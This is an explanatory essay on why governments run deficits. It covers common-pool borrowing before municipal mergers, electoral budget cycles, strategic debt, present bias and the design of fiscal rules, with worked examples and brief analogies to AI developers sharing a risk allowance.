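| Finland | Saarimaa and Tukiainen | Strength of the incentive to free-ride | Stronger incentive, more debt and less cash |

Houlberg estimates that a municipality's net debt per resident grew by about 78 kroner less from 2001 to 2006 for each extra percentage point of the new population it supplied. Debt per resident therefore grew by roughly 3,900 kroner more in a municipality that supplied 10 percent of the new population than in one that supplied 60 percent.

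Blom-Hansen's contrary result for the same reform probably comes from what he counted. He concentrated on spending beyond the budget, and Hansen points out that the policy areas he chose cover only half of running costs. A council that included a new sports hall in its budget from the start would not have counted as overspending. Its cash balance would still have fallen, so Houlberg's measure captures the spending whether or not it was budgeted.

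Hansen also objects that the law of 1/*n* concerns the number of groups, not a municipality's share of the population. The two are equivalent when all the partners are the same size, because each share is then exactly 1/*n*. When sizes differ, a council that cares about its own residents' bill should look at its share. Houlberg found that the number of partners made no difference once he took shares into account, but Hansen found the reverse for running costs. Few partners usually means large shares, so it is hard to separate the two effects using the Danish reform.

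The 1952 Swedish mergers are the hardest case for the theory. The two-year model implies that a municipality should borrow another half a year's revenue, about 100 kronor per resident, each time the ratio of its partners' population to its own rises by one. Jordahl and Liang estimated a change of −0.08 kronor, with a standard error of 0.15. They suggest that councils spent as much as they could on whatever projects were available. This seems plausible for places with at most 500 residents, whose partners were on average almost fifteen times their size. If a council is already borrowing all it can, a smaller share of the bill can't make it borrow more. Councillors from a tiny place also had little chance of a seat in the new municipality, which may have made them less active. Among municipalities with more than 1,000 residents, the simpler methods show more borrowing by those with relatively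 larger partners, but the standard errors are about as large as the estimates.

Tyrefors found the predicted result in the later reform. Jordahl and Liang think his design is weaker because the planners of that reform chose mergers on economic grounds, and the same economic conditions could have affected borrowing. Jordahl and Liang studied the 1952 reform because economics played little part in its plan. Even so, there is now evidence from three countries that small partners took more advantage of mergers than large ones, and the 1952 reform is the only one for which no study supports this.

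### Larger councils

Before the merger studies, most researchers compared spending with the number of legislators. Jordahl and Liang describe two American examples. Reza Baqir found that US cities with larger councils spent more in the 1990s, and Thomas Gilligan and John Matsusaka found that US states with more seats in the upper house spent more per person between 1960 and 1990. In either case, something else, such as voters who want a lot of public services, might have caused both the extra seats and the extra spending.

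Swedish and Finnish law ties the size of a council to the size of the municipality, so a town just above a legal threshold has more councillors than a town just below it but should otherwise be similar. Per Pettersson-Lidbom compared towns on either side of the thresholds and found that larger councils spent less, the opposite of what the law of 1/*n* predicts. Peter Egger and Marko Koethenbuerger used the same method in Bavaria, where state law also sets council size by population, and found that larger councils spent more.

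Both designs are better than a plain comparison of large and small councils, but neither quite tests the model of five districts and one tax bill. A town of fixed size that adds a councillor divides the same residents among more councillors, so Primo and Snyder's reversal can apply.

Many councillors represent the whole town rather than a district. They may have no neighbourhood to favour, in which case adding members doesn't split the budget among more competing interests. More councillors might even reduce spending, if more people question what officials ask for. Bavarian voters can concentrate their votes on individual candidates, which gives candidates a reason to please a particular village or sports club, while Swedish voters choose mainly between party lists. This could explain why Bavaria and Sweden differ, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Finnish voters also choose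 individuals, and larger Finnish councils spent less.

Threshold studies also rely only on the few towns close to a population threshold. If another rule, such as the one setting the mayor's pay, changes at the same threshold, the comparison measures the combined effect of both changes.

In a 2023 meta-analysis of thirty articles, Danilo Freire and colleagues found no robust effect of legislature size on government spending in either direction. Given these mixed results, the number of legislators looks like a poor measure of a common pool. In a merger, by contrast, it's clear which residents each council answers to and who will pay its debts.

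### Borrowing in the laboratory

Researchers can set the efficient amount of debt in a laboratory, but they can't observe it in a real treasury. Marco Battaglini, Salvatore Nunnari and Thomas Palfrey asked groups of volunteers to act as small legislatures over two periods. Each legislature bargained over how much to spend on a public good that benefited every member and how much to pay individual members. It could borrow in the first period and repay in the second. The volunteers chose inefficient policies, as the theory predicts. When a proposal needed a larger majority to pass, they borrowed less and invested more in the public good.

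A simpler invented case shows why the majority matters. A legislature of *n* members has revenue of 50 in each of two years and can borrow against the second. In the first year a coalition of *q* members spends an amount *S* and divides it equally. In the second year a new coalition, picked at random, divides what is left. If a member's satisfaction is the square root of the money received, each member of the first coalition wants to maximise

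$$\sqrt{\frac{S}{q}}+\frac{q}{n}\sqrt{\frac{100-S}{q}}$$

The fraction *q*/*n* is the member's chance of belonging to the second coalition. The best choice is

$$S=\frac{100}{1+(q/n)^2}$$

With five members and a majority of three, the coalition spends 73.5 in the first year, so it borrows 23.5, almost half of a year's revenue. If four votes are needed, it borrows 11. If all five must agree, it borrows nothing, because everyone who gains from the debt will also help to repay it. The motive for borrowing is close to that of a government that expects to lose the next election.

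The experiment can show that these incentives are enough to produce excess debt even without voters, lobbyists or recessions. It can't measure how much of an actual country's debt those incentives explain, because the volunteers play for small sums and have no reputation to protect and no finance minister to restrain them.

### The rush before closing time

In Sweden, Jordahl and Liang found essentially no extra borrowing in 1947, the year after parliament approved the merger plan. Extra borrowing then came to about 7 kronor per resident in 1948, 11 in 1949, 3 in 1950 and 7 in 1951. The peak came just before the 1950 local elections, so some of the borrowing may have funded ordinary pre-election spending at other people's expense.

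Danish councils overspent much later. Hansen found excess running costs only in 2006, the last year before the mergers. Hansen explains that the state can punish overspending only after it sees a municipality's accounts, which are published about six months after the year ends, so the councils no longer existed when their 2006 accounts came out.

The Danish government had expected councils to spend heavily before the mergers, as they had before earlier ones. From 2004 it required state approval for larger construction projects. In 2005 it made municipalities deposit surplus cash where they couldn't spend it, and for 2006 it froze local tax rates and threatened to cut grants to councils that broke their budgets. Houlberg still found the large declines in cash and increases in debt described above. He thinks the rush would have been worse without the restrictions.

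The requirement to have construction approved may have partly undermined its own purpose, because in 2006 the power to approve it passed from the state to local committees of politicians from the merging municipalities. Houlberg suggests that these politicians could bargain informally, with one town getting its sports hall and another its housing for the elderly, which is a small-scale example of universalism.

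Councils are probably least restrained just before they merge. In an ordinary shared budget, as Houlberg notes, the same people meet again the next year and can punish anyone who took too much. A council that is about to disappear can't be punished this way. The merger results are therefore good evidence that the incentive to overspend exists, but they are a poor guide to how much a permanent pool with the same members would overspend.

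The municipal mergers are more directly relevant to the months before a permanent pool begins. By analogy, if governments announced that a shared risk allowance would start in some future year, each AI developer would have a reason to release its most dangerous systems before then. Systems already in use or copied would remain dangerous after the starting date, much as the old councils' debts outlived the councils. If the shared limit counted these systems, developers who had rushed would have used up part of everyone else's allowance, and if it ignored them, the true risk would exceed the limit from the first day. Governments could weaken the incentive by charging each developer individually for anything it released after the announcement, but they would first need a way to measure the risk each system adds.

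## Short terms in office and borrowing against a successor

The Swedish and Danish councils rushed to borrow because they knew when they would disappear. A national government seldom knows when it will lose power, but it knows that it might lose the next election and that its successor would then have to repay what it borrowed.

Economists connect elections with debt in three ways that people often confuse. A government may spend more before an election to win votes. Voters may ask for too much because borrowing hides what public services cost. And a government that expects to lose may borrow so that its successor has less to spend, which is called strategic debt. Alesina and Perotti were right to separate models of naive voters from models of strategic debt, because a government that has given up hope of winning gains nothing from its voters' mistakes.

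### Spending before an election

In 1975 the economist William Nordhaus described how a government could improve its chances of re-election by stimulating the economy just before the vote. Brender and Drazen (2006) note in *How Do Budget Deficits and Economic Growth Affect Reelection Prospects?* that he had monetary policy in mind, with the government accepting more inflation in exchange for lower unemployment. This works only on voters who judge a government by recent conditions. Nordhaus later argued that such voters needn't be foolish. Most people can't tell which conditions a government caused, so judging it by growth, unemployment and inflation may be a reasonable shortcut.

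Researchers found little evidence that rich economies grow faster before elections, so they began studying budgets, which governments control more directly. A regular rise in the deficit in election years is called a political budget cycle.

Kenneth Rogoff argued in 1990 that such a cycle could arise even among rational voters if they can't directly observe how competent a government is. In an invented example, taxes bring in 100, which an ordinary government turns into 100 units of public services and a competent one into 110. Voters see the services before the election and the debt only afterwards. Either government values winning at 20 and puts the later trouble from borrowing *b* at *b*²/20.

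If the competent government provides 110 without borrowing, an ordinary one can look just as competent by borrowing 10 to provide the same amount, at a cost of only 5. So the competent government borrows 10 and provides 120. An ordinary government would have to borrow 20 to match that, which would cost it everything it stood to gain. Voters then re-elect the government that provides 120, which is in fact the better one, but the country ends up with a deficit that served only to show the government's competence. In a later version by Min Shi and Jakob Svensson, politicians set the budget before they know how competent they will turn out to be, so all of them borrow before an election.

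Brender and Drazen (2005), in *Political Budget Cycles in New versus Established Democracies*, measured the cycle in 68 democracies between 1960 and 2001. They compared each country's election years with its other years, controlling for income, trade, the age of the population and the state of the economy. The figures below are changes in the central government's budget balance in an election year, as a percentage of GDP. A democracy counts as new during its first four elections.

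| Group | Countries | Change in balance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All democracies | 68 | −0.35 | 0.12 |
| New democracies | 36 | −0.87 | 0.27 |
| New democracies, without the former communist economies | 26 | −0.68 | 0.29 |
| Old democracies | 32 | −0.11 | 0.14 |

The average result comes entirely from the new democracies. Brender and Drazen suggest that voters there have little experience of elections and lack the institutions and experienced media that would help them recognise a budget designed to win votes. The estimate for old democracies is not significantly different from zero, but a cycle of up to about a third of a percent of GDP is within its margin of error. Tax revenue in old democracies fell by 0.22 percent of GDP in election years, which is significant only at the 10 percent level.

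Even if borrowing does rise around elections, this would explain very little of the long rise in debt. If an old democracy had held an election every four years from 1980 to 2015, borrowed an extra 0.11 percent of GDP each time and never repaid it, its debt would have grown by about one point of GDP, while the G7's debt rose by about forty points before the financial crisis.

The wider literature is also less solid than it looks. Mandon and Cazals (2019) pooled 1,037 regressions from 46 studies and found little, if any, systematic evidence that national leaders manipulate budgets to win re-election. They found much clearer evidence that researchers selectively report results showing such manipulation, although this bias has shrunk over 25 years. A separate pool of 1,198 estimates from 88 studies published between 2000 and 2015 shows that spending and debt rise around elections, even after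 correcting for selective publication. That rise is small, however, so neither pool suggests a large average effect.

### Whether voters see the price

James Buchanan and Richard Wagner argued in 1977 that borrowing hides the price of government, because people notice a tax as soon as they pay it but hardly anyone notices a bond issue. Services funded by borrowing therefore seem cheaper than they are, and voters ask for more of them. Economists call this fiscal illusion, the opposite of Ricardian equivalence.

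Suppose a service that costs *x* is worth 10 ln *x* to voters. If they pay for it with taxes, they want the government to spend 10. If the government borrows the money and they notice only half of what they will later repay, they want it to spend 20. Two districts that split the bill for each other's projects would overbuild by the same amount. The remedies differ because showing people the full cost would reduce the spending that these voters want but not the spending that the districts want.

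Fiscal illusion would operate every year, so it could explain a steady rise in debt where an election cycle can't. Yared gives two reasons to doubt it. Voters who can't see the cost of deficits would have no reason to demand legal limits on them, yet many countries have adopted such limits. It is also unclear whether differences in voters' understanding, over time or between countries, would match the differences in debt. Wallace Oates reviewed studies of several kinds of fiscal illusion and thought the ideas were plausible but that none had compelling evidence. Polls in Germany and the United States have found majorities that want less public debt but oppose both higher taxes and lower spending. These people may be under an illusion, or each may hope that somebody else will pay, which is the common-pool problem.

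Elections offer a better test than polls. If borrowing hid the cost of government, deficits should win votes. Brender and Drazen examined about 350 election campaigns in 74 democracies between 1960 and 2003 and found no group of countries in which deficits helped the leader. In established democracies, raising the budget surplus by one percent of GDP went with a 7 to 9 point higher chance of re-election if done in the election year, and a 3 to 4.5 point higher chance if done earlier in the term. These are large effects, since only about half of the leaders who stood again in person won. The published version, Brender and Drazen (2008), draws the same conclusion.

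The popularity may have come first, however, because a government confident of winning can cut the deficit with less political risk. A test on 306 election cycles in high-income democracies between 1961 and 2015 addressed this by isolating the part of each country's deficit that moved with deficits abroad. It did not confirm the earlier result, and governing parties lost votes when they improved the budget in an election year. *Political budget cycles and election outcomes*, which covers 65 democracies from 1975 to 2005, finds hardly any budget cycle around elections in most of those countries and, where one exists, a small electoral gain for the governing parties.

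It is still unclear whether election-year deficits win or lose votes in rich democracies. Where studies find a gain in votes, it is too small to suggest that voters are unaware of the cost.

Borrowing before elections is harder to explain in new democracies. Governments there do it even though voters don't reward them for it, as Brender and Drazen (2007) point out in *Electoral Fiscal Policy in New, Old, and Fragile Democracies*. Perhaps the leaders are as new to elections as the voters are, and believe that spending wins votes.

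### Leaving less for a successor

Strategic debt doesn't require voters to misunderstand anything. Suppose a government has *W* to spend over two years, with no interest and an election in between. It wins with probability *p* and then spends what is left. If it loses, a rival spends the remainder on things that mean nothing to the first government. If satisfaction is again the logarithm of spending, the government chooses its first-year spending *g* to maximise

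$$\ln g + p\,\ln(W-g)$$

and the best choice is

$$g=\frac{W}{1+p}$$

A government that is certain of re-election spends half of the money in the first year. With an even chance it spends two-thirds, and with one chance in four it spends 80 percent. If the money arrives as equal tax revenue in both years, the government borrows nothing when re-election is certain, a third of a year's revenue when the chance is even, and 60 percent of a year's revenue when the chance is one in four.

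In general, a government with probability *p* of re-election borrows a fraction (1 − *p*)/(1 + *p*) of a year's revenue. When *p* is 1/*n*, *n* groups sharing a treasury borrow the same fraction. A single government with a one-in-three chance of re-election therefore borrows as much as three groups do because, like each of those groups, it expects to benefit from only a third of what it leaves behind.

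Losing office isn't enough to produce this result. The government must also dislike what its successor will do with the money. Suppose it values a successor's spending at a fraction θ of its own. Then

$$g=\frac{W}{1+p+(1-p)\theta}$$

If the parties want the same things, θ is 1 and the government spends half in the first year however likely it is to lose. If θ is one-half and the government has an even chance of losing, it spends 57 percent instead of 67. Swiss municipalities show how this might work in practice. *Electoral Budget Cycles and Strategic Use of Debt* explains that coalition governments are a central feature of Swiss politics, so neither side gains or loses much when the majority changes. That also weakens the motive to overspend to stay in office.

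By analogy, a leading AI developer that expected rivals to overtake it would have a reason to use up a shared risk allowance early. Here *p* would be its chance of still leading later, and θ would be the value it placed on what rivals would do with the rest of the allowance. A developer that thought its rivals careless would set θ close to zero, and might justify its haste by arguing that the more careful company should go first.

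In *A Positive Theory of Fiscal Deficits and Government Debt* (1990), Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini assumed that political parties want to spend public money on different things. A government that cares about defence and expects a successor that cares about welfare borrows to buy defence now, because the cuts needed to repay the debt will fall mostly on welfare. Any government likely to lose office has this motive, whatever its politics. Debt therefore ends up too high, and the excess is larger when the parties disagree more or the government is less likely to be re-elected.

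Persson and Svensson (1989), in *Why a Stubborn Conservative would Run a Deficit*, considered parties that disagree about how much to spend. In a simple illustration, a conservative government holds office this year and is certain to lose to a left-wing rival, which will govern next year. Both dislike high taxes and missing their spending targets. If *g* is a year's spending and *T* its taxes, the conservative wants to keep 3(*g* − 40)² + *T*² low over the two years, and the rival wants to keep (*g* − 74)² + *T*² low. If in office for both years, the conservative would spend and tax 30 a year, and the rival 37.

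Taxes will be higher next year, so tax smoothing gives the conservative a reason to tax more now and leave a surplus. But each unit of debt it leaves will make the rival spend half a unit less, which gives it a reason to borrow. With these numbers the second reason is stronger, and the conservative borrows 4. It spends 31 and taxes 27, and the rival then spends 35 and taxes 39.

The result depends on the conservative minding a missed target more than its rival does, which the 3 in its formula represents. If both gave their targets the same weight, the two reasons would cancel and the conservative would borrow nothing. Persson and Svensson call the extra weight stubbornness. They show that a conservative government that is more stubborn than its successor borrows more than it would if it expected to stay in power. Spending then ends up between the levels that the two governments would each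 have chosen. A stubborn left-wing government would instead leave a surplus, to encourage a conservative successor to spend more.

### The evidence from Swedish towns

Alesina and Tabellini predict that left-wing governments that expect to lose will borrow more, while Persson and Svensson predict that they will borrow less. Pettersson-Lidbom tested this on Swedish local governments in *An Empirical Investigation of the Strategic Use of Debt* (2001). Four earlier studies had found no systematic evidence of strategic debt, which did not surprise him, because the US federal government has held too few elections to show a pattern and the rich countries differ too much to pool. His data covered 277 municipalities between 1974 and 1994. They all voted on the same day every three years under the same rules, and most had a clearly left-wing or right-wing government.

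Nobody records how likely a town council thinks it is to lose the next election. Pettersson-Lidbom first used whether the council did lose, which is a poor measure of what it expected, and then improved on this by using how often power had changed hands in that municipality. Power had never changed hands in 117 municipalities and had changed hands at least three times in 90.

He found that a right-wing government certain of defeat accumulated 1,654 kronor more debt per resident than one certain of staying in office, about 15 percent of average debt. A left-wing government certain of defeat accumulated about 1,280 kronor less, or 11 percent. This matches Persson and Svensson's prediction and contradicts Alesina and Tabellini's. Left and right disagreed about how much to spend, as the theory requires. In a companion study of the same towns, he found that a change of power from left to right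 cut spending by 1.6 percent immediately and by around 12 percent in the long run.

The method could mislead if towns where power often changes hands differ from politically safe ones in some other way that affects their debt. Pettersson-Lidbom tested for lasting differences in debt between municipalities and found none that were significant. He also followed the same towns over time. In election years, governments that went on to win raised their debt by 6 to 7 percent, whichever side they were on. Right-wing governments that went on to lose raised it by 12 percent, and left-wing ones that lost by only 1.5 percent. This comparison makes the main result more convincing because it doesn't depend on differences between towns. It also shows that municipal debt in an old democracy can follow a clear election cycle, even though Brender and Drazen found no such cycle in the central budgets of old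 democracies.

The invented example fits the Swedish pattern less well in one detail. The conservative is the stubborn one in the example, but the left-wing government would also borrow, by about 3, if it expected the conservative to replace it. Taxes would be lower under the conservative, so the left would have reason to postpone some of them. If the left were the stubborn side, both would save. To produce the Swedish pattern, each side would have to be more stubborn than the other, which is impossible in so simple an example, though a richer model might allow it.

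The opposite reactions of left and right also matter for deficit bias because they can offset each other. Pettersson-Lidbom found that debt grew no faster in municipalities where power often changed hands than where it seldom did. Strategic borrowing seems to have happened in Sweden, but it changed which governments left debt and did not clearly increase the total.

Yared nevertheless thinks that closer elections could help explain the long rise in national debt. Winning margins in US presidential elections have shrunk since the mid-1980s, and so has the average lead of governing parties in the legislatures of rich countries. A party with a smaller lead has more reason to spend while it can. But US debt began rising in the mid-1970s, about ten years before presidential margins started to narrow. And if national parties behave like Swedish ones, closer elections would make right-wing governments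 borrow more and left-wing governments borrow less, so total debt could rise or fall.

Yared's explanation also requires that rival parties can't hold each other to a promise. In the two-year example, if two parties each have an even chance of winning in each year, both would gain from a promise to spend half of the money each year. Before the first election, keeping that promise would be worth as much to each party as having about 6 percent more money. The winner of that election would then want to break the promise and spend two-thirds of the money that year.

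## Time inconsistency: plans a government will not keep

A party is time-inconsistent if its best plan before the election is no longer the one it wants after winning. A government can have this problem even if it has no rival and wants only what its citizens want.

### Houses on the flood plain

Kydland and Prescott (1977) give the standard account in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. They call a policy consistent if, at every date, the government makes the best choice available, given what people have already done and that it will keep choosing this way. The best overall plan usually fails this test, because people act on what they expect the government to do later.

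One of their examples is a flood plain where nobody should build. If people knew that the government would never pay for levees there, they would stay away. But they know that once enough houses stand on the plain, protecting them will be worth the cost. So they build, and the government builds the levees. The government never makes a choice that is bad in the circumstances.

In a two-period version, let *x* stand for people's decisions, π for policies and *S* for the result that everyone wants to maximise. People's first decision *X*₁ depends on both policies. The best second-period policy satisfies

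$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial \pi_2}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_2}+\frac{\partial X_1}{\partial \pi_2}\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial x_1}\right]=0$$

The last term, which begins with ∂*X*₁/∂π₂, is the effect of expected levees on the decision to build houses. By the second period the houses are already there, so the government drops that term and solves a different equation.

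Their best-known example concerns inflation. Suppose each point of unexpected inflation lowers unemployment by one point from its normal 5 percent, and the public's total harm is the square of inflation plus four times unemployment. Whatever people expect, the government does best by choosing 2 percent inflation. People therefore come to expect 2 percent, unemployment stays at 5, and the harm is 24. A binding promise of zero inflation would have kept the harm to 20. But once people believed the promise, the government could lower the harm to 16 by breaking it.

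Kydland and Prescott insist that the failure is "not due to myopia", since the government takes the whole future into account. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that this result was surprising because the failure happens even in a society of identical households, where nobody disagrees. For the same reason, it does not yet explain deficit bias. Yared notes that a well-meaning government that can't commit to repaying debt, or to a path of interest rates, may borrow either too much or too little. A steady tendency towards debt arises only if the government's own priorities shift as each year arrives.

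### 120 to spend over three years

Present bias is extra weight on the present over all later dates. Yared writes the weights that a biased government puts on this year, next year and the year after as 1, βδ and βδ². The factor δ is ordinary patience, and β, a number below 1, is the bias. This year, the government values the year after next δ times as much as next year. Once next year arrives, the government values the year after it only βδ times as much.

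Take a government with 120 to spend over three years, no interest, δ equal to 1 and β equal to one-half. Satisfaction in each year is the logarithm of spending. A public that cares equally about all three years wants 40, 40 and 40. The government in year 1 maximises

$$\ln g_1+\tfrac12\ln g_2+\tfrac12\ln g_3$$

so it spends 60 and plans 30 for each of the other years. In year 2 there is 60 left. The government now counts year 2 fully and year 3 by half, so it spends 40 and leaves 20.

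If the 120 arrives as revenue of 40 a year, the government borrows 20 in year 1 and plans to repay 10 in each of the next two years. In year 2 it balances the budget and repays nothing, so the whole debt falls on year 3. An observer who saw only the year 2 budget would find nothing wrong with it.

With logarithmic utility, the government spends 60 in year 1 whether or not it foresees its own backsliding, because leaving more raises spending in both later years by the same proportion, however the later government divides what is left. But a year 1 government that foresees the backsliding would give up almost 3 percent of the 120 to hold year 2 spending to 30. The public weights the three years equally, so for it the actual path of 60, 40 and 20 is as good as a steady 36.3 a year, and 60, 30 and 30 is as good as a steady 37.8.

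A government that set the budget one year earlier would give all three years the same weight of one half, and would choose 40, 40 and 40. Every government in this position wants a strict limit that begins after its own turn. Legal limits on deficits, spending or debt, known as fiscal rules, fit this pattern. Yared reports that the number of countries with such rules rose from 7 in 1990 to 92 in 2015.

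People also use the word "inconsistent" for several other things that need different remedies, such as plain impatience. If the weights were 1, ½ and ¼, the government would plan to spend 68.6, 34.3 and 17.1, and in year 2 it would still want to spend 34.3 and 17.1. It might be spending too fast, but it would keep to its plan and see no point in a rule.

Responding to news is not time inconsistency. A sensible plan says what to do if there is a war, so a government that borrows when war comes is following its plan. A government is also consistent if it promised restraint only as long as its neighbours showed it, and gave it up when they did. A rule that binds a single government would cure its present bias but would not restrain its neighbours. AI developers have cited both new circumstances and their rivals' conduct as reasons for withdrawing safety commitments, so distinguishing these reasons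 from time inconsistency matters for AI too.

### Bias without a biased person

A government can be time-inconsistent even if nobody in it has a psychological bias toward the present. In the strategic-debt example, a government with an even chance of re-election counted the following year by half. If it has an even chance of holding power in every later year, its weights are 1, ½ and ½, as in the three-year example. The inconsistency depends on the possibility of returning to power. If a party that lost could never return, its weights would be 1, ½ and ¼, and it would be impatient but not time-inconsistent.

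A common pool has a similar effect. In the earlier two-year example, the *n* groups together spend as much in the first year as a single government with β equal to 1/*n*. Yared cites a proof by Andrew Hertzberg that, under some assumptions about preferences, a group of consistent spenders who share a pool behaves over time like one present-biased spender.

Time inconsistency can arise from disagreement about patience alone. Suppose two people must choose a single path of public spending. One values each year at 0.9 times the year before, and the other at 0.5 times. Averaging their weights gives 1, 0.7 and 0.53 for the first three years. Seen from the first year, the third year is worth 0.53/0.7, or about 76 percent, of the second. When the second year arrives and they average again, the third is worth only 70 percent of it. The impatient person has almost no influence over the distant future,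 because they hardly care about it, but regains equal influence over each year as it arrives.

Jackson and Yariv (2014), in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, prove that adding up people's satisfaction in this way produces a present bias whenever their patience differs at all. Their companion article, *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), proves more broadly that any method of combining people's preferences must be time-inconsistent if it never rejects an option that everyone prefers and doesn't simply obey one person. In the 2014 paper's experiment, volunteers chose on behalf of a group. Three-quarters of them showed present bias, and fewer than 2 percent were time-consistent.

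The theorem proves that a bias exists but not how large it is. If the two people in the example had 120 to spend, they would plan to spend 53.8, 37.7 and 28.5 in successive years, but would actually spend 38.9 in the second year. That is just over 1 more than planned, compared with 10 in the three-year example, even though one of them is far more patient than the other.

*Collective intertemporal choice* offers a way out of the theorem by separating two properties that look identical in one person. Time consistency means that a plan that is best at one date stays best later, and time invariance means that preferences look the same from every date. A group can be consistent if it gives up invariance. For example, the two people could agree at the start to keep using 0.7 and 0.53 in the second year, which amounts to giving the patient person more influence as time passes. Democracies instead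 give each voter one vote again at every election. This restart causes the inconsistency, and a constitution that outlasts elections could reduce it.

Yared connects this with ageing. Older voters have less reason to care about distant taxes, and surveys find that they value fiscal restraint less than younger people do. That would help explain why debt grew fastest in the countries that aged fastest. But those countries also faced the largest pension bills, so we can't tell from the correlation whether debt grew because voters were impatient or because governments were slow to meet a rising cost.

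### What a limit should allow

If present bias were the only problem, fixing spending in advance would solve it. But a government sometimes has a good reason to spend more, and outsiders often can't check that reason. A rule can refer to GDP or the stock of debt, which outsiders can observe, but they can't easily measure how deep a banking crisis is or what the army really needs.

In this invented example, a government has 100 to spend over two years. The public's satisfaction is θ ln *g* + ln(100 − *g*), where *g* is spending this year and θ measures this year's need. θ is 1 in an ordinary year and 3 in a crisis, which happens one time in ten. The government gives the second year half the weight the public does. The last column converts the expected loss of satisfaction, compared with the best possible result, into a share of the money.

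| Rule | Spending in an ordinary year | Spending in a crisis | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 50 | 75 | 0 |
| No rule | 66.7 | 85.7 | 5.4% |
| Cap at 50 | 50 | 50 | 2.4% |
| Best single cap, 54.5 | 54.5 | 54.5 | 1.9% |
| Either up to 50 or exactly 81 | 50 | 81 | 0.2% |

A rule that allowed 50 in ordinary years and 75 in crises would fail, because a government in an ordinary year would rather claim a crisis and spend 75. The last rule works so well because the government would not falsely claim a crisis to spend 81, which would leave too little for later. But that rule would be useless in practice, because it depends on there being exactly two levels of need. A government whose need fell between the two would have to choose between spending far too little and far too much.

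Manuel Amador, Iván Werning and George-Marios Angeletos worked out the general problem in 2006. According to Yared, they found that the best rule is a simple threshold, such as a cap on deficits or spending, under certain assumptions about how hidden needs are distributed and what the government prefers. Without those assumptions, the best rule can have several thresholds. The cap should be tighter when the government's bias is stronger, because it then prevents more waste, and when hidden needs vary less, because it then blocks fewer justified requests.

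Some rules include an escape clause. The Swiss government can exceed its limit after a natural disaster, in a severe recession or because of a change in accounting methods, but only if a supermajority of the legislature agrees. Yared and Marina Halac found that such a clause generally improves on a plain cap if needs vary enough, the bias is strong enough and the procedure is not too burdensome. People can disagree about what counts as a disaster, and resolving the disagreement takes time.

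### Limits that governments can break

Governments also have to comply with a cap, but according to IMF research that Yared cites, they follow their fiscal rules only about half the time.

Suppose the cap in the invented case is 50 and any breach destroys 6 percent of the money. An ordinary government stays under the cap because breaking it is worth only about 5.5 percent of the money to it. A government in a crisis breaks the cap and is still better off after the penalty. The public's expected loss is 1.8 percent, a little less than with the best cap that nobody ever breaks. If the penalty is halved to 3 percent, every government breaks the cap and incurs the penalty every year, and the public's expected loss rises to 8.2 percent, compared with 5.4 percent under no rule at all.

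The arithmetic depends on the penalty being pure waste. If another government collected the fine and spent it usefully, a mild penalty would be ineffective but not harmful. But real punishments, such as market panic or a political standoff, tend to hurt the public as well. Halac and Yared studied a government whose punishments are both limited in size and harmful to society. They found that, under some conditions, the best rule is a single limit with the largest feasible penalty for any breach. Punishments that grew with the size of the breach would do less harm but also produce less discipline. They also found that a limit nobody ever breaks can be too loose if extreme shocks are rare enough.

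A large penalty works only if somebody will impose it. In 2003 France and Germany broke the European Union's deficit rules, the European Commission and the Council disagreed about what to do, and neither country paid any penalty. In Halac and Yared (2025), *A Theory of Fiscal Responsibility and Irresponsibility*, no outside enforcer exists, so only the actions of later governments can punish a government.

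In their model a new government takes office in every period. It sees a need θ that later governments don't see, and it chooses how much to borrow to maximise

$$\alpha\,\theta\,U(g)+\delta V$$

where *U*(*g*) is satisfaction from spending, *V* is the public's future welfare and α, which is greater than 1, is the bias. An α of 2 has the same effect as a β of one-half. Each government wants its successors to be careful, since it gets no private benefit from spending after it leaves.

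Governments alternate between a responsible phase and an irresponsible one. In the responsible phase, they stay under a deficit limit because breaking it would set a precedent for their successors to overspend. When the need to spend is severe enough, a government breaks the limit anyway, and the irresponsible phase begins. Governments then borrow even more than their own bias would lead them to, because a large enough deficit restores restraint. Eventually a big shock produces that deficit, and the responsible phase returns. The overspending that punishes the breach is therefore temporary, and it requires no sacrifice, because each government that carries it out enjoys the spending.

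This cycle arises only if a government's needs are hidden from its successors. If later governments could see exactly how bad a crisis had been, they could forgive a justified breach and punish only an unjustified one, and the threat of punishment would be enough to prevent unjustified breaches. Phases also arise only when the bias is large enough, because a slightly biased successor isn't much of a threat.

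Halac and Yared point to waves of tax rises and spending cuts that began and ended in recessions and outlasted changes of party. The United States passed deficit-cutting laws in 1990 under a Republican president and in 1993 under a Democrat. After the financial crisis, the United States, the United Kingdom and several euro countries began another round, most of which ended when the pandemic hit. Chile's government broke its own fiscal rule in 2009, and the next government kept ignoring it. These episodes fit the theory without testing it. The model has many possible outcomes, and the paper concentrates on the one that is best for society, which real governments have no obvious way of selecting.

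### When the money is borrowed to invest

All of these models treat borrowing as a way to spend sooner. A government may also borrow to build things that pay for themselves. Bergmann and Moretti (2026), in *Trading budget deficits for public investment*, give a present-biased government both options. In year 1 it divides its income *y*₁ and borrowing *b* between current spending *c*₁ and investment *i*. In year 2 it spends its income *y*₂ and the return on the investment, less what it must repay:

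$$c_1+i=y_1+b,\qquad c_2=y_2+F(i)-Rb$$

Without a rule, the government borrows too much but invests the right amount, because even a short-sighted government gains from a project that earns more than the interest. Under a binding cap on borrowing, each unit of investment has to come out of current spending, which the government values too highly, so it invests too little.

In this example, income is 50 in both years, the interest rate is zero, the return is 2√(10*i*), and β is again one-half. The index is the steady level of spending that would be as good as the two years together, scaled so that the best outcome is 100.

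| Rule | Deficit | Investment | Spending, year 1 | Spending, year 2 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 15 | 10 | 55 | 55 | 100 |
| No rule | 33.3 | 10 | 73.3 | 36.7 | 94.3 |
| Cap at the ideal deficit | 15 | 4.1 | 60.9 | 47.8 | 98.1 |
| Best cap | 12.5 | 3.6 | 58.9 | 49.4 | 98.1 |
| Balanced budget | 0 | 1.7 | 48.3 | 58.3 | 96.5 |

Capping the deficit at 15 cuts current spending by about a sixth and investment by more than half, but it is still a good rule. Bergmann and Moretti prove that limiting the deficit to what an unbiased planner would choose is always better than having no rule, and setting this limit doesn't require knowing how biased the government is. A balanced budget is better than no rule only when the bias is strong. If β in the example were 0.8, having no rule would score 99.4 and a balanced budget 97.5.

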